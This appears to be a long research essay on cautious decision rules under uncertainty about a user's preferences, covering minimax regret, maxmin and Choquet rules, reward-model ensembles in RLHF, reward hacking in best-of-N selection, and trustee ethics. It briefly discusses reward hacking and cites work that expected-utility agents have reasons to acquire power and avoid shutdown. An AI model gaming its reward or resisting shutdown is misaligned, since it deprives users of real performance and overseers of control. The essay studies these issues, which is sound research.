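In 2009, Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier applied minimax regret to planning when only bounds on the reward function are known. Their software finds the policy with the lowest maximum regret. If that regret is too high, it asks the user whether the reward for a particular action exceeds some value. Each answer narrows the bounds, and the software repeats the process until the maximum regret is low enough.

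In 2015, Benjamin Armbruster and Erick Delage considered a person who has compared only a few gambles. Their method takes every utility function that fits those comparisons and selects the option whose lowest expected utility across those functions is highest. Maccheroni had earlier derived this worst-case rule from axioms.

In 2020, Daniel Brown, Scott Niekum and Marek Petrik developed a method that learns a posterior distribution over reward functions from demonstrations. It chooses a policy that maximizes a weighted average of expected return and conditional value at risk, which is the average return over the worst few per cent of reward functions. Unlike the other two methods, it needs a prior.

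### Minimax loss over the feasible set

Lazzati and Metelli do without a prior as well. They start from what the learned reward is for. An application consists of a set of possible outputs *x* and a loss *L*(*r*, *x*), which is the cost of choosing *x* if the true reward function is *r*. In planning, this is the shortfall from the best policy, and in imitation it is the gap between the learner's return and the demonstrator's. Their method chooses the output that reaches

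*I* = min max *L*(*r*, *x*),

where the maximum is over all reward functions *r* in the feasible set and the minimum is over outputs *x*. In these applications, every reward function has some output with no loss, so the loss is a regret and the rule is Savage's minimax regret.

They call *I* the uninformativeness of the feedback for the application, and it can differ greatly between applications. For example, the user picked a formal letter over a warm one when both were brief. Her feedback has an uninformativeness of 0 for choosing between another brief formal letter and another brief warm one, because the formal one is at least as good under every candidate reward. Its uninformativeness is 1, the largest possible value, for choosing between a brief letter and a long formal one, because either letter could be worth 1 and the other 0. A designer who finds *I* too high has to collect other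 feedback or accept a guarantee weaker than a worst-case one.

In the road example, the feedback put Alice's preference for steering right between −0.62 and 1.02. The best estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be off by at most 0.82, while an arbitrary member of the feasible set could be off by as much as 1.64. The true value was 0.39, so the midpoint was off by only 0.19, though the learner couldn't have known that.

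If the output is itself a reward function, the most robust choice may lie outside the feasible set. Suppose a user is known to value either formality at 1 and warmth at 0, or the reverse, and the loss is the straight-line distance between reward functions. Picking either candidate risks a distance of 1.41, while valuing both qualities at 0.5 gives a distance of 0.71 in either case. The robust estimate therefore describes a user whom the evidence has ruled out. Lazzati and Metelli suggest a loss of this kind for designers who don't yet know how they will use the reward. When the use is known, it is better to measure the loss in that use, because two reward functions that are far apart can still recommend the same letter.

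Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates the difference between two policies. It finds the largest and smallest differences that the feedback allows, then returns their midpoint and half the distance between them. Both searches are convex optimisation problems, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. With high probability, the loss is at most *I* plus a chosen margin, and the reported uninformativeness is correct to within the same margin. The data needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but halving the margin takes about four times as much data.

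The guarantee holds only if some reward function satisfies every constraint with some margin. It therefore applies when the demonstrator may fall short of the best policy by a known positive amount, but not when the designer assumes the demonstrator is exactly optimal. It also requires error-free comparisons. The road simulation used exact policies and transition probabilities, so it illustrates the method but does not test how well it works with limited data.

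### Ten reward models and one answer

Developers of language models usually represent uncertainty about the reward with an ensemble of several reward models trained on people's comparisons of responses. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models still gave widely varying scores to one short answer about who created Superman.

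An ensemble contains only the reward functions that a particular training procedure reached, which are a small part of the feasible set. Models with the same architecture may all end up in the same part of it. The minimum over ten models is therefore not guaranteed to be the minimum over every reward function that fits the data.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes an approach closer to the feasible set. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the answer and draws a confidence region around the best estimate of the weights. A cautious system then scores each answer by the lowest reward that any weights in the region give it, which is again the worst-case rule over utility functions.

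For ensembles, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, use the example of a suspicious answer that eight of ten models score highly and two flag as bad. If the scores are 8 and 0, the common rules give very different values:

| Rule | Calculation | Value | Counterpart in decision theory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | (8 · 8 + 2 · 0) / 10 | 6.4 | Expected utility with equal probabilities |
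| Entropic rule, β = 4 | −4 · ln(0.8 · e^(−2) + 0.2) | 4.71 | Multiplier preferences |
| Average of the worst 40% | (0 + 0 + 8 + 8) / 4 | 4 | Choquet integral with a distorted probability |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | Maxmin over all distributions on the models |
| Mean minus variance | 6.4 − 10.24 | −3.84 | None of the rules so far |

The third rule is conditional value at risk at a level of 40%. To write it as a Choquet integral, let *p*(*A*) be the share of models in a group *A* and define

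ν(*A*) = max(0, (*p*(*A*) − 0.6) / 0.4).

Eight models make up a share of 0.8, so their capacity is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The answer scores at least 0 under every model and 8 more under these eight, so its value is 0 + 8 · 0.5 = 4. An improvement that applies to at most 60% of the models adds nothing to this value, because the worst 40% might not include any of those models.

This capacity is convex, so the rule is also a maxmin rule. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) define conditional value at risk this way in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*. Their "risk envelope" contains every distribution that multiplies each original probability by at most 1 divided by the level. At 40% the factor is at most 2.5, so no model can have a probability above 0.25. The expected score is lowest when the two models that flagged the answer get 0.25 each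 and the rest share 0.5, which again gives 4. Unlike the credal set for the letter, this set's size depends on a level the designer picked.

Like any distorted probability, conditional value at risk can't represent a gap in one part of the evidence. With the even split and a level of 40%, the brief reply is worth 0, the formal and friendly replies are worth 0.33 each, and the plain reply is worth 1.5, so the assistant would send the plain reply.

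A more basic problem is that the variance penalty can rank an answer below one that is no better under any model. It gives our answer a value of −3.84, which is lower than every model's score, so no weighting of the models could produce it. An answer that scores 0 under all ten models has a value of 0 and ranks higher, although our answer scores at least 0 under every model. The rule is therefore not monotone, so the guarantee from the off-switch game doesn't apply to it. Suppose eight hypotheses give an action a utility of 8 and two give it −5. Deferring to a human who makes no mistakes yields 8 under the first eight and 0 under the other two, which a robot using this rule would also value at −3.84. Switching off has a value of 0, so the robot would switch itself off instead of asking.

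This problem depends on the penalty's weight and the units of the scores. With these ten scores, the value falls below the lowest score if the weight is above 0.625. If we divide all the scores by ten but keep the weight at 1, the value is 0.54, and our answer again beats the one that scores 0 everywhere. Variance is in squared units, so a weight that works for one reward model may be far too large for another.

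### One derivation for three rules

Thomas Coste and colleagues introduced three rules for ensembles: the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty. Hahami and colleagues derive all three from a single formula. They start with the usual training objective, the policy's expected reward minus β times its relative entropy from a reference policy, which is usually the model before this stage of training. They replace each answer's score in this objective with an effective reward.

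This is the value that multiplier preferences would give the answer, with β in place of θ:

effective reward = −β · ln E_*p*(e^(−*r*/β)),

where E_*p* is the average over the distribution *p* of the models' scores. If β is very large, the effective reward is the mean, and as β approaches 0 it approaches the minimum.

The variance penalty comes from expanding the formula as a series:

effective reward = μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …,

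where μ is the mean score, σ² the variance and κ₃ the average cubed deviation from the mean. For a normal distribution, every term after the variance is zero. The variance penalty is then exactly right if its weight is 1/(2β).

Our ten scores are far from normally distributed, so the approximation is inaccurate. At β = 4, the penalty's weight should be 1/8, which gives 5.12, too high compared with the exact 4.71. A weight of 1 corresponds to β = 0.5 and gives −3.84, far below the exact 0.80. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation as a default for small ensembles, because a few scores are not enough to estimate the later terms. With five models, even the estimate of the variance has a typical error of about 71%.

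They present the weight 1/(2β) as a principled default that leaves nothing to tune. But this depends on using the same β for caution about the scores and for distance from the reference policy, which they acknowledge play different roles. How far a developer lets the policy move has no obvious connection to how reliable the reward models are.

The same paper also derives an optimistic version, β · ln E_*p*(e^(*r*/β)), by treating the choice of an answer as a Bayesian inference problem. Under this version, our answer has a value of 7.24, above the mean of 6.4. An ordinary expected utility maximizer would use the mean, because the training objective is linear in the reward. The mathematics therefore doesn't show that uncertainty should lower an answer's value. A developer who chooses the pessimistic version adds an attitude to ambiguity, as economists do with φ or α.

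### Offsets and separate minima

Comparisons leave a constant undetermined for each prompt, and each model in an ensemble may end up with a different value for it. Suppose two models score answers A and B, and we add 10 to both of the second model's scores.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Minimum | Mean | Model 2 plus 10 | New minimum | New mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
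| A | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 11 | 5 | 8 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 14 | 3 | 8.5 |

The mean favours B both times, but the minimum and the variance penalty, with a weight of 0.1, both switch from B to A. An ensemble that uses either rule without fixing the constants may choose an answer because of a constant that the feedback never determined.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) deals with this before taking the minimum. It trains several language models on different parts of the data. Each model implies a reward for every answer, based on how much more probable the answer is under that model than under the reference model. The method then subtracts the model's average reward for other answers to the same prompt, taken from data the model wasn't trained on. In the example, subtracting each model's average reward for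 A and B gives a minimum of −1.5 for A and −1 for B, whatever constant we add.

Centring makes the choice independent of the arbitrary constants, but it assumes that the average answer to a prompt is equally good under every model, an assumption that comparisons can't test. Xu and colleagues make a broader assumption of the same kind by centring rewards over all the trajectories in the data, so a trajectory's reward is the log odds that it would beat an average one.

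Ensemble rules usually take each answer's minimum score across the reward models, then average those minima over the answers a policy might give. Suppose answer A scores 10 and 0 under two models, B scores 0 and 10, and C scores 4 under both. The minimum is 0 for A and B and 4 for C, so the system gives C. But a policy that tosses a fair coin between A and B has an expected score of 5 under both models. As with the letter, it is better to average over the coin toss before taking the minimum.

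### Does caution improve the results?

The simplest way to optimise for a reward model is best-of-*N* sampling, in which a language model writes *N* answers and the system picks the one with the highest score. As *N* grows, the system finds more good answers, but also more that score well only because of errors in the reward model. Researchers call the second effect reward hacking. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) try to prevent it in *From Curiosity to Caution* by subtracting a penalty from the score of each unusual answer.

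Yu and colleagues train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and use its squared prediction error as the measure of uncertainty. The system then subtracts a multiple of this error from each answer's score and picks the answer with the highest result. Since there is only one reward model, adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores can't change the choice. The relative scale of score and error can, so they first standardise both on a separate set of answers.

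They tested the method with a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on problems with known correct answers. The problems came from GSM8K (grade-school maths), MATH-500 (harder maths) and BigBench-Hard (a mixture of reasoning tasks). They trained the second network only on GSM8K.

| Problems | System picks by | Best accuracy at any *N* | Accuracy at *N* = 512 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% |
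| GSM8K | Penalty only | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| GSM8K | Both | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | Reward model | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| MATH-500 | Penalty only | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| MATH-500 | Both | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | Reward model | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| BigBench-Hard | Penalty only | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | Both | 18.5% | 11.0% |

The penalty prevents most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model's score works better than combining it with the penalty. The system then picks the most typical answer, so the gain there is probably due more to this reward model's poor quality than to a better way of acting on uncertain preferences. The type of uncertainty measure also matters. With features from a random network instead of the reward model's own, accuracy on GSM8K at *N* = 512 never rose above 74.9%.

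Banerjee and colleagues instead changed how the policy is trained. Ordinary training penalises every departure from the reference policy equally, but their version multiplies the penalty for each answer by the variance of its score. The reference policy acts as a default, somewhat like the current plan in Bewley's theory, and the system needs stronger evidence to depart from it when the scores are less reliable.

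The experiments covered seven combinations of language model and reward source, with 80 policies trained in the ordinary way and 80 with the new penalty for each combination. Average reward was statistically the same in all seven, but the policies trained with the penalty varied less and were less likely to end up worse than the reference policy. For GPT-2 with an ensemble of ten reward models, the share that did worse fell from 29% to 5%. For Mistral-7B with scores from Gemini 1.5 Flash, it fell only from 48% to 41%.

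Two features of the design make these results hard to interpret. First, in six of the seven combinations, a language model gave a range of scores for each answer. Training used random scores from that range, and the midpoint counted as the true reward, so the errors were pure noise around the truth, which is the case that suits the method best. Second, the new penalty can be much stronger than the ordinary one. A range 20 points wide has a variance of about 33, so the stated objective penalises departures on that answer 33 times as heavily as ordinary training does. Some of the added stability may come from the model changing less during training, which a developer could achieve without estimating any uncertainty.

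Xu and colleagues tested conditional value at risk with a learned distribution of rewards. The distribution is wider for trajectories that people have compared less often. One task was to steer a simulated ant-like robot to a destination past a region where random noise disturbs its movements. The table gives averages over four training runs with 100 test episodes each.

| Method | Mean reward | Mean of the worst 10% | Steps in the risky region |
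| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single reward function, maximize the mean | −1,815 | −3,092 | 58 |
| Reward distribution, maximize the mean | −1,768 | −2,635 | 53 |
| Reward distribution, maximize conditional value at risk | −1,896 | −2,215 | 22 |

The last two rows use the same kind of reward model, so the difference between them comes from the decision rule. Caution improved the worst episodes by 420 points but lowered the average by 128. The same trade-off appeared with a simulated swimming robot, where the cautious method had the lowest mean of the seven methods tested but the best results in the worst 10% of episodes.

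However, noise in the risky region made the robot's movements unpredictable. It also made the recorded trajectories more varied, so each trajectory appeared in fewer comparisons. A robot that knew the true reward exactly would still have had a reason to avoid the region. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the robot's caution came from uncertainty about preferences and how much came from the known physical risk.

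Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned two language models, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3-8B, on comparisons that favoured safer answers. They report that the cautious versions gave fewer harmful answers to 280 test prompts, as judged by GPT-4o. Harmful answers were rare in the training data, so the reward model was uncertain about them. The rule would also discourage good answers that are rare.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reports the largest effect, up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking in small simulated worlds. The method gives a reward less weight when the value estimates in an ensemble disagree or when annotators disagree. The tests used simulated annotators. Real annotators might disagree because they want different things, and discounting the reward wouldn't settle whose wishes should count.

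Singha also states an assumption that other methods often leave implicit, that the error in the reward is bounded by an increasing function of the measured uncertainty. If this holds, disagreement among the models is a reliable warning of error, but an error that all the models share produces no disagreement and so goes undetected.

### When the models share an error

Suppose all ten reward models give a score of 8 to an answer that sounds confident but is wrong. The mean is 8, and so are the minimum, the average of the worst 40%, the entropic value and the mean minus variance. None of these rules can protect the user from an error that every model makes.

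The models are likely to share errors because they usually learn from the same feedback. If the evaluators mistakenly believed that the robot hand had grasped the ball, each model will learn to reward a hand that only appears to grasp it. Training more models on those judgements won't produce one that gives this behaviour a low reward.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much averaging can help. They split each judge's score into the answer's true quality, a constant for the prompt and an error that depends on the answer. If *J* judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, then

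variance of the mean error = σ² · (1/*J* + ρ · (*J* − 1)/*J*).

If the errors of ten judges have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the average of those errors has 55% of the variance of a single judge's error. The ten judges are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2. In tests with real reward models, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

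Searching through more answers makes a given level of error more harmful, because selection favors answers whose rewards are overestimated. If the mean error has variance *v* and its extreme values are no more common than in a normal distribution, then with *K* candidates the selected answer's error averages at most √(2*v* · ln *K*). Going from 2 candidates to 32 raises this limit by a factor of 2.2. Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't affect which answer is selected.

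A general capacity could represent part of the problem. Suppose the eight models that score our earlier answer 8 all learned from one dataset, and the two that score it 0 learned from another. A developer who trusts the datasets equally could put a mass of 1/2 on each group. The Choquet value is then the average of the two groups' lowest scores, which is 4. Training another eighty models on the first dataset wouldn't change this value if they also scored the answer 8, but it would raise the mean from 6.4 to 7.8. None of the systems in this section uses this kind of capacity. Where their rules are Choquet integrals, a group's capacity depends only on how many models it contains, not on which ones.

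Even this wouldn't reveal an error common to both datasets. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation based only on the judges' scores can detect an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates some answers by 3 points, the scores are the same as if those answers were 3 points better and the judges were right. Disagreement measures only the part of the errors that differs between judges, which is also the part that averaging reduces. Disagreement can therefore be high when the average score is reliable and low when the average is unreliable.

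They also compared six ways of combining five judges. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K problems, and the judges' combined scores determined which answer to select. For 44 of the problems, at least one answer was correct. The plain mean selected a correct answer for 12 of these, the minimum and a penalty for disagreement for 13 each, and the best single judge for 9. The differences between the rules are too small to show that any is better than the mean, and every rule failed on more than two thirds of these 44 problems. Using five judges instead of one helped by about 3 percentage points on average.

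Detecting an error that all the judges in an ensemble share requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a program that checks the answer. A stronger AI judge is a poor substitute, because its errors look exactly like an error that all the other judges share. Two outside judges with unrelated errors would solve this in theory. The scores of two judges from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank answers in opposite orders. No program can check whether a user would prefer a formal or a friendly letter, so the best outside evidence would have to come from the user.

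## Whether caution under ambiguity is justified when acting for someone else

If every reward model makes the same error, no way of combining their scores protects the user from it. Caution can help only with gaps in knowledge that the assistant is aware of, such as the unknown split between formal and friendly replies. A person choosing for herself may be as cautious about such a gap as she likes, but an assistant choosing for her needs a reason to be cautious, because she gets the worse letter if the caution is misplaced.

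### An argument for caution

One can state the case for caution in four steps:

1. The evidence about what the person wants supports no single probability distribution.
2. An agent should not act on more precise beliefs than its evidence supports.
3. The person bears the loss if the agent guesses wrong.
4. Therefore, the agent should give extra weight to the hypotheses under which its act does badly.

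Step 1 is often true, because preferences can remain undetermined no matter how much feedback there is. But this doesn't affect the choice if the same act is best under every distribution that fits the evidence.

Step 2 gives the assistant reason not to rely on the even split. But maxmin evaluates a formal reply as though every unexplained case called for a friendly one, and the records don't support that either. A rule that used only the best case would fit the records equally well. Without evidence about the split, the assistant has reason to leave formal and friendly unranked, but not to fear one split more than another.

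Any reason for pessimism therefore has to come from step 3. The user bears the loss, but she also gets the gain, and equal losses and gains of utility matter equally to her, whoever chooses the letter. The conclusion follows only if someone who acts for another person has a stronger duty to keep her from doing badly than to help her do well.

### Good bets that maxmin refuses

One drawback of pessimism is that it can prevent trade. *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2022) discusses an investor who can buy or sell one unit of an asset that will be worth either 1 or −1. Suppose her credal set puts the probability of 1 anywhere between 1/4 and 3/4, so the asset's expected value is between −0.5 and 0.5. Under maxmin, she doesn't trade at any price between −0.5 and 0.5, because the lowest expected profit is negative whether she buys or sells. For example, it is −0.25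 if she buys at −0.25 or sells at 0.25.

Now suppose the price is equally likely to be −0.25 or 0.25 and tells her nothing about the asset's value. If she buys at the low price and sells at the high one, her average profit is 0.25 whether the asset is worth 1 or −1. She gives up this gain if she refuses to trade at either price. Maxmin would recommend buying low and selling high if she had to place her order before seeing the price.

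Maxmin can also be less cautious than its name suggests, because it guards only against uncertainty the designer has classed as ambiguous. Suppose an assistant books travel for a user and has no idea how likely she is to care more about speed than about comfort. A reserved train seat is worth 5 if she cares more about comfort and 9 if she cares more about speed. A standby ticket for a flight has a known 10% chance of getting her to a family wedding, which would make it worth 100, and is otherwise worth −5. The flight's expected utility is 5.5 whichever she cares about more, while the train's could be as low as 5, so maxmin selects the flight, even though it has a 90% chance of leaving her worse off than the train would.

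This isn't absurd, since the gamble is worth 5.5 on her utility scale, but it would surprise someone who chose maxmin to keep users out of trouble. Expected utility selects the train if the probability that she cares more about speed is above 1/8.

A Bayesian can get much of the caution people want by using the right utilities, as with risk aversion about money. A Bayesian can also collect more information, delay a decision, or be suspicious of a bet offered by someone who knows more.

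*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of two tests for tuberculosis. Test A misses 10% of people who have the disease and wrongly flags 1% of those who don't. Test B misses 1% and wrongly flags 10%.

If one person in 20 has the disease, B catches 4.5 more cases than A for every 1,000 people but leads to 85.5 more needless treatments. B is then the better test if a missed case is worse than 19 needless treatments. If one person in five has the disease, B is better if a missed case is worse than 4 needless treatments. A doctor who knows only that the rate is somewhere between these two should therefore use B if she thinks a missed case is worse than 19 needless treatments, and A if she thinks it is less bad than 4. She needs a prior, or a rule for ambiguity, only if she thinks a missed case is as bad as some number of needless treatments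 between 4 and 19.

### The complete class theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald found a more general connection between cautious rules and priors. A decision procedure specifies what to do after each possible observation, and a Bayes procedure is one that is best under some prior. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, proved that, under weak conditions, for any procedure, some Bayes procedure does at least as well whatever the truth is.

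With a finite number of hypotheses and acts, the reasoning is short:

1. Write each act as a list of its utilities under the hypotheses, and add every random mixture of the acts. These lists form a convex set, which means that the average of any two of them is also in the set.
2. Take an act *x* that no mixture beats under every hypothesis. All the imaginable lists that would beat *x* under every hypothesis form another convex set, and the two sets don't overlap.
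3. Two convex sets that don't overlap have a flat boundary between them. With two hypotheses it is a line, and here it passes through *x*. The boundary consists of the lists for which some weighted sum of the utilities equals a constant.
4. None of the weights is negative, since otherwise a large enough improvement on *x* would end up on the wrong side. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are a prior under which no available act is better than *x*.

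*Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* (Kuzmics, 2017) applies Wald's theorem to ambiguity. The usual ambiguity-averse rules never select an act if another available act beats it under every hypothesis. If a person can choose any random mixture of acts and commit herself to the result, those mixtures are also available acts, so whatever she chooses maximizes expected utility under some prior, even though her preferences may violate expected utility. Kuzmics points out that this is true even of Wald's own worst-case rule.

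How much the theorem implies depends on what counts as a hypothesis. If the hypotheses are the three kinds of reply the user might want, a brief reply passes the test because it is best under a prior of 40% for brief and 30% each for formal and friendly. But the records rule out that prior, since they put the probability of brief at a third. If the hypotheses are instead the possible splits between formal and friendly, choosing between the formal and friendly replies by a fair coin toss does better than the brief reply under every split. An assistant that can commit to a coin toss therefore won't send a brief reply under maxmin.

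A designer can program an assistant to follow the result of the coin flip. Bayesians and their critics would then disagree about how the designer should arrive at the assistant's choices, and no longer about whether those choices fit a prior.

The theorem does not help with that. Under maxmin with random mixtures, the prior that fits is the least favourable one, which makes the best act's expected utility as low as possible. For the letter, this happens to be the even split. Suppose we double all the utilities under hypothesis 3, so that a friendly reply is worth 20 to a user who wants one. The least favourable prior then moves to 44% for formal and 22% for friendly, and the maxmin choice is to send a formal reply with probability 3/4.

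Maxmin therefore sends fewer friendly replies once they matter more to the people who want them. A friendly reply now gains so much when it is right that sending it with probability one in four is enough to make expected utility 5.33 under every split. A Bayesian who started from the even split would keep that split, because the size of the stakes is not evidence of what the user wants, and would send a friendly reply every time.

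### Does an AI system have to maximize expected utility?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that neither people nor AI systems are irrational if they violate the axioms of expected utility theory. To the argument that a trader could exploit an agent with incomplete preferences, they reply that the agent can protect itself by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. They also cite a result that, for a large class of utility functions, no efficient algorithm can make choices that satisfy the axioms.

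Even an agent that did comply might not be easier to understand. Almost any behaviour, even doing nothing, maximizes some utility function, so knowing that a system maximizes expected utility does little to help predict what it will do. The complete class theorem has a similar limitation, since the prior that a choice fits may be one that nobody would defend.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give two further reasons for building systems without complete preferences. A user may not yet have decided between two careers, and an assistant that ranked them anyway might steer her towards one. They also cite work showing that, for a wide range of utility functions, an agent that maximizes expected utility has a reason to acquire power and avoid being shut down.

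These arguments weaken the claim that an assistant must use a single prior, but they don't support pessimism. Maxmin and the Choquet rule rank every pair of options, so an assistant that used either could steer the undecided user just as an expected utility maximizer could. They also aren't easier to compute, since finding the worst member of a credal set usually takes more work than calculating one expected utility. If the arguments support any of the alternatives, they support the rules that leave some pairs of options unranked.

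### The duties of a trustee

Lawyers, doctors and financial advisers have duties that people acting for themselves do not. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that the developer of an AI system that makes risky decisions for its users has a duty of care, which requires precautions against foreseeable harm. A developer who knows about a danger and does too little about it is reckless, and one who should have found out about it but didn't is negligent. By this standard, a developer should at least find out which preferences the feedback leaves open.

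Lara Buchak, who defended risk-weighted expected utility, proposes more specifically that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume that person has the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. Her example is a driver who finds that the rear seat belts in a shared car are broken. He needs the passengers' permission to drive them without seat belts, but he can stop to fix the belts and make everyone late without asking, even if all the passengers would have preferred to leave on time.

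Buchak's principle concerns risk, but it has an obvious counterpart for ambiguity. An assistant that doesn't know how its user feels about unknown odds would assume she dislikes them as much as a reasonable person could.

Clatterbuck and colleagues object that Buchak considers only the harm of exposing people to bad outcomes and not the harm of depriving them of good ones. They reproduce an investment firm's figures for what $10,000 would have become between 1970 and 2014:

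| Portfolio | Final value | Largest loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative | $389,519 | 14.0% |
| Moderate | $676,126 | 32.3% |
| Aggressive | $892,028 | 44.4% |

An adviser who put every client whose risk tolerance was unknown into the conservative portfolio would have left them with less than half of what the aggressive portfolio produced. Nobody knew in 1970 that shares would do so well, so this doesn't show that the aggressive portfolio was the right choice. But Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that a client who wanted to take more risk could fairly complain. Anyone who says that her lost earnings matter less than lost savings is already taking a risk-averse view, so that claim can't be a neutral reason for adopting one.

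The seat belt example is persuasive partly because the possible injury is severe and the delay is short. If the driver took a three-hour detour to avoid a slightly busier road, the passengers would expect him to ask about that too. A Bayesian would agree in both cases, for the ordinary reason that an injury is far worse than a short delay.

The need to justify her decisions may give a trustee another reason to treat ambiguity differently. An assistant that sends a brief reply can point to the one third of recorded cases that support it, but one that sends a formal reply can't explain why it didn't send a friendly one. This is a reason not to guess without disclosing it, but it doesn't favour the brief reply, because the assistant could justify a fair coin toss equally well, and the toss has a higher expected utility.

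The toss is especially attractive to a designer whose assistant writes for many people. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that many people would refuse a single coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750, but would accept a hundred of them. A hundred tosses gain $12,500 on average, with only about a 7% chance of an overall loss.

Repetition reduces risk in this way, but not ambiguity. If the assistant sends formal replies to a million users with records like these, their average utility could be anything from 1.33 to 6.67, because one guess about the split affects them all. If it tosses a coin separately for each reply, the average will be very close to 4 whatever the split.

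### Is ambiguity itself a burden?

Thomas Rowe and Alex Voorhoeve defended ambiguity aversion on moral grounds in 2018. Jabarian (2019), in *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion*, describes their view with the example of Ann, who will go blind without treatment. One treatment has a known 50% chance of curing her, and the other is so new that nobody can estimate its chances. Rowe and Voorhoeve hold that facing unknown odds is a burden that makes a person's prospects worse, so Ann's doctor should choose the familiar treatment. They assume only that a rational person may be averse to ambiguity, not that she must be.

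Rowe and Voorhoeve's view also covers groups. Suppose a treatment will cure either Ann or another patient, Bea, but nobody knows the odds. Exactly one of them will recover, but each patient's own chance is unknown, and they count that against the treatment. A treatment that would cure both or neither, again with unknown odds, also makes the outcome for the group as a whole ambiguous.

If the designer permanently assigned a random half of the million users to formal replies and the other half to friendly ones, the overall average would be close to 4, but each user would still have an unknown chance of getting what she wants. Tossing a coin separately for every letter removes the ambiguity about both the average and each user's chance.

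Jabarian objects with a course of treatment that consists of two doses. The doctor may use medicine A, which has a known 50% chance of success, or medicine B, whose chance is unknown, and may use the same one twice. In his simplified model, the treatment works if the two doses match, like two balls of the same colour drawn from an urn with replacement. Using A twice works with probability 0.5. If *p* is the unknown share of one colour in B's urn, using B twice works with probability

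*p*² + (1 − *p*)²,

which is 0.5 if *p* = 0.5 and higher otherwise. At *p* = 0.7, for example, it is 0.58. B twice is therefore at least as good as A twice whatever *p* is, but a doctor who avoids unknown odds with each dose will choose A both times.

The objection succeeds against treating every contact with ambiguity as a burden. But a doctor who evaluates whole courses of treatment need not reject B, although Jabarian suspects that any model of decision-making under ambiguity would rank it below A. Maxmin values both courses at 0.5, and alpha-maxmin ranks two doses of B higher if it gives any weight to the best case. Rowe and Voorhoeve could reply that the burden on Ann is the ambiguity of her chance of being cured, and that two doses of B never give her a lower chance than A does. The doctor would have to commit to both doses in advance, since a cautious doctor who reconsidered after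 the first might go back to A.

If Ann is willing to face the unknown odds, Jabarian sees no reasonable justification for a planner to impose caution on her and so deprive her of a better result.

### Whose attitude should count?

Clatterbuck and colleagues take three possible answers from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, who wrote about risk:

- **Deferential.** The agent adopts the attitude of the person it acts for.
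- **Required.** The agent adopts an attitude set by some outside standard.
- **Permissive.** The agent may adopt any reasonable attitude, including its own or its designer's.

On one view, whether caution is justified depends on the agent's role. An assistant that writes in the user's name represents her, so it should take risks as she would. A retirement fund is more like a tool, and its provider can offer a few versions with fixed levels of risk and publish their results. On this view, the answer also depends on why her attitude to risk matters. If it is only a strategy for getting what she wants, a better strategy serves her just as well. But she may also mind how someone gambled with her savings, even if she ended up with more money.

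Deference is harder to apply to ambiguity about preferences. In the letter example, the user presumably knows which reply she wants, so only the assistant faces ambiguity. The relevant attitude is how she wants someone to act for her when that person doesn't know what she wants, which is different from her own dislike of unknown odds. A designer who can ask her about this for today's letter could simply ask which reply she wants, but her answer about how to act for her could still guide the assistant later, when nobody can reach her.

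A designer's own attitude toward ambiguity is a doubtful guide to how cautious an assistant should be. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite the legal practice of compensating people more readily for actual losses than for missed gains. A developer who expects complaints about bad letters an assistant sends, but not about good letters it never sends, has a reason to make the assistant more cautious than users would like.

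A public standard has more authority, especially if other people bear some of the loss. A self-driving car shouldn't go 30 miles an hour over the speed limit just because its owner enjoys risk, and doctors don't order every possible test for a very anxious patient. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. For a letter-writing assistant, such a standard might specify when the assistant must ask the user, but probably not how much weight to give the worst split, which the user's attitude could still determine.

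### Measuring attitudes to ambiguity

A designer who wants to defer to users has to find out their attitudes to ambiguity. One measure is the matching probability, which is the known chance of winning a prize at which a person finds that chance and an ambiguous bet on the same prize equally good. Because the prize is the same, her utility for money doesn't affect the result.

An urn holds black and white balls in unknown proportions. If a person's matching probability is 40% for each colour, the two add up to 80%, and the 20-point shortfall from 100% measures her ambiguity aversion. With ten possible colours, a person who is neutral towards ambiguity would have a matching probability of 10% for each. Someone whose matching probability is 20% for each likes ambiguity in that case, even if she disliked it with two colours.

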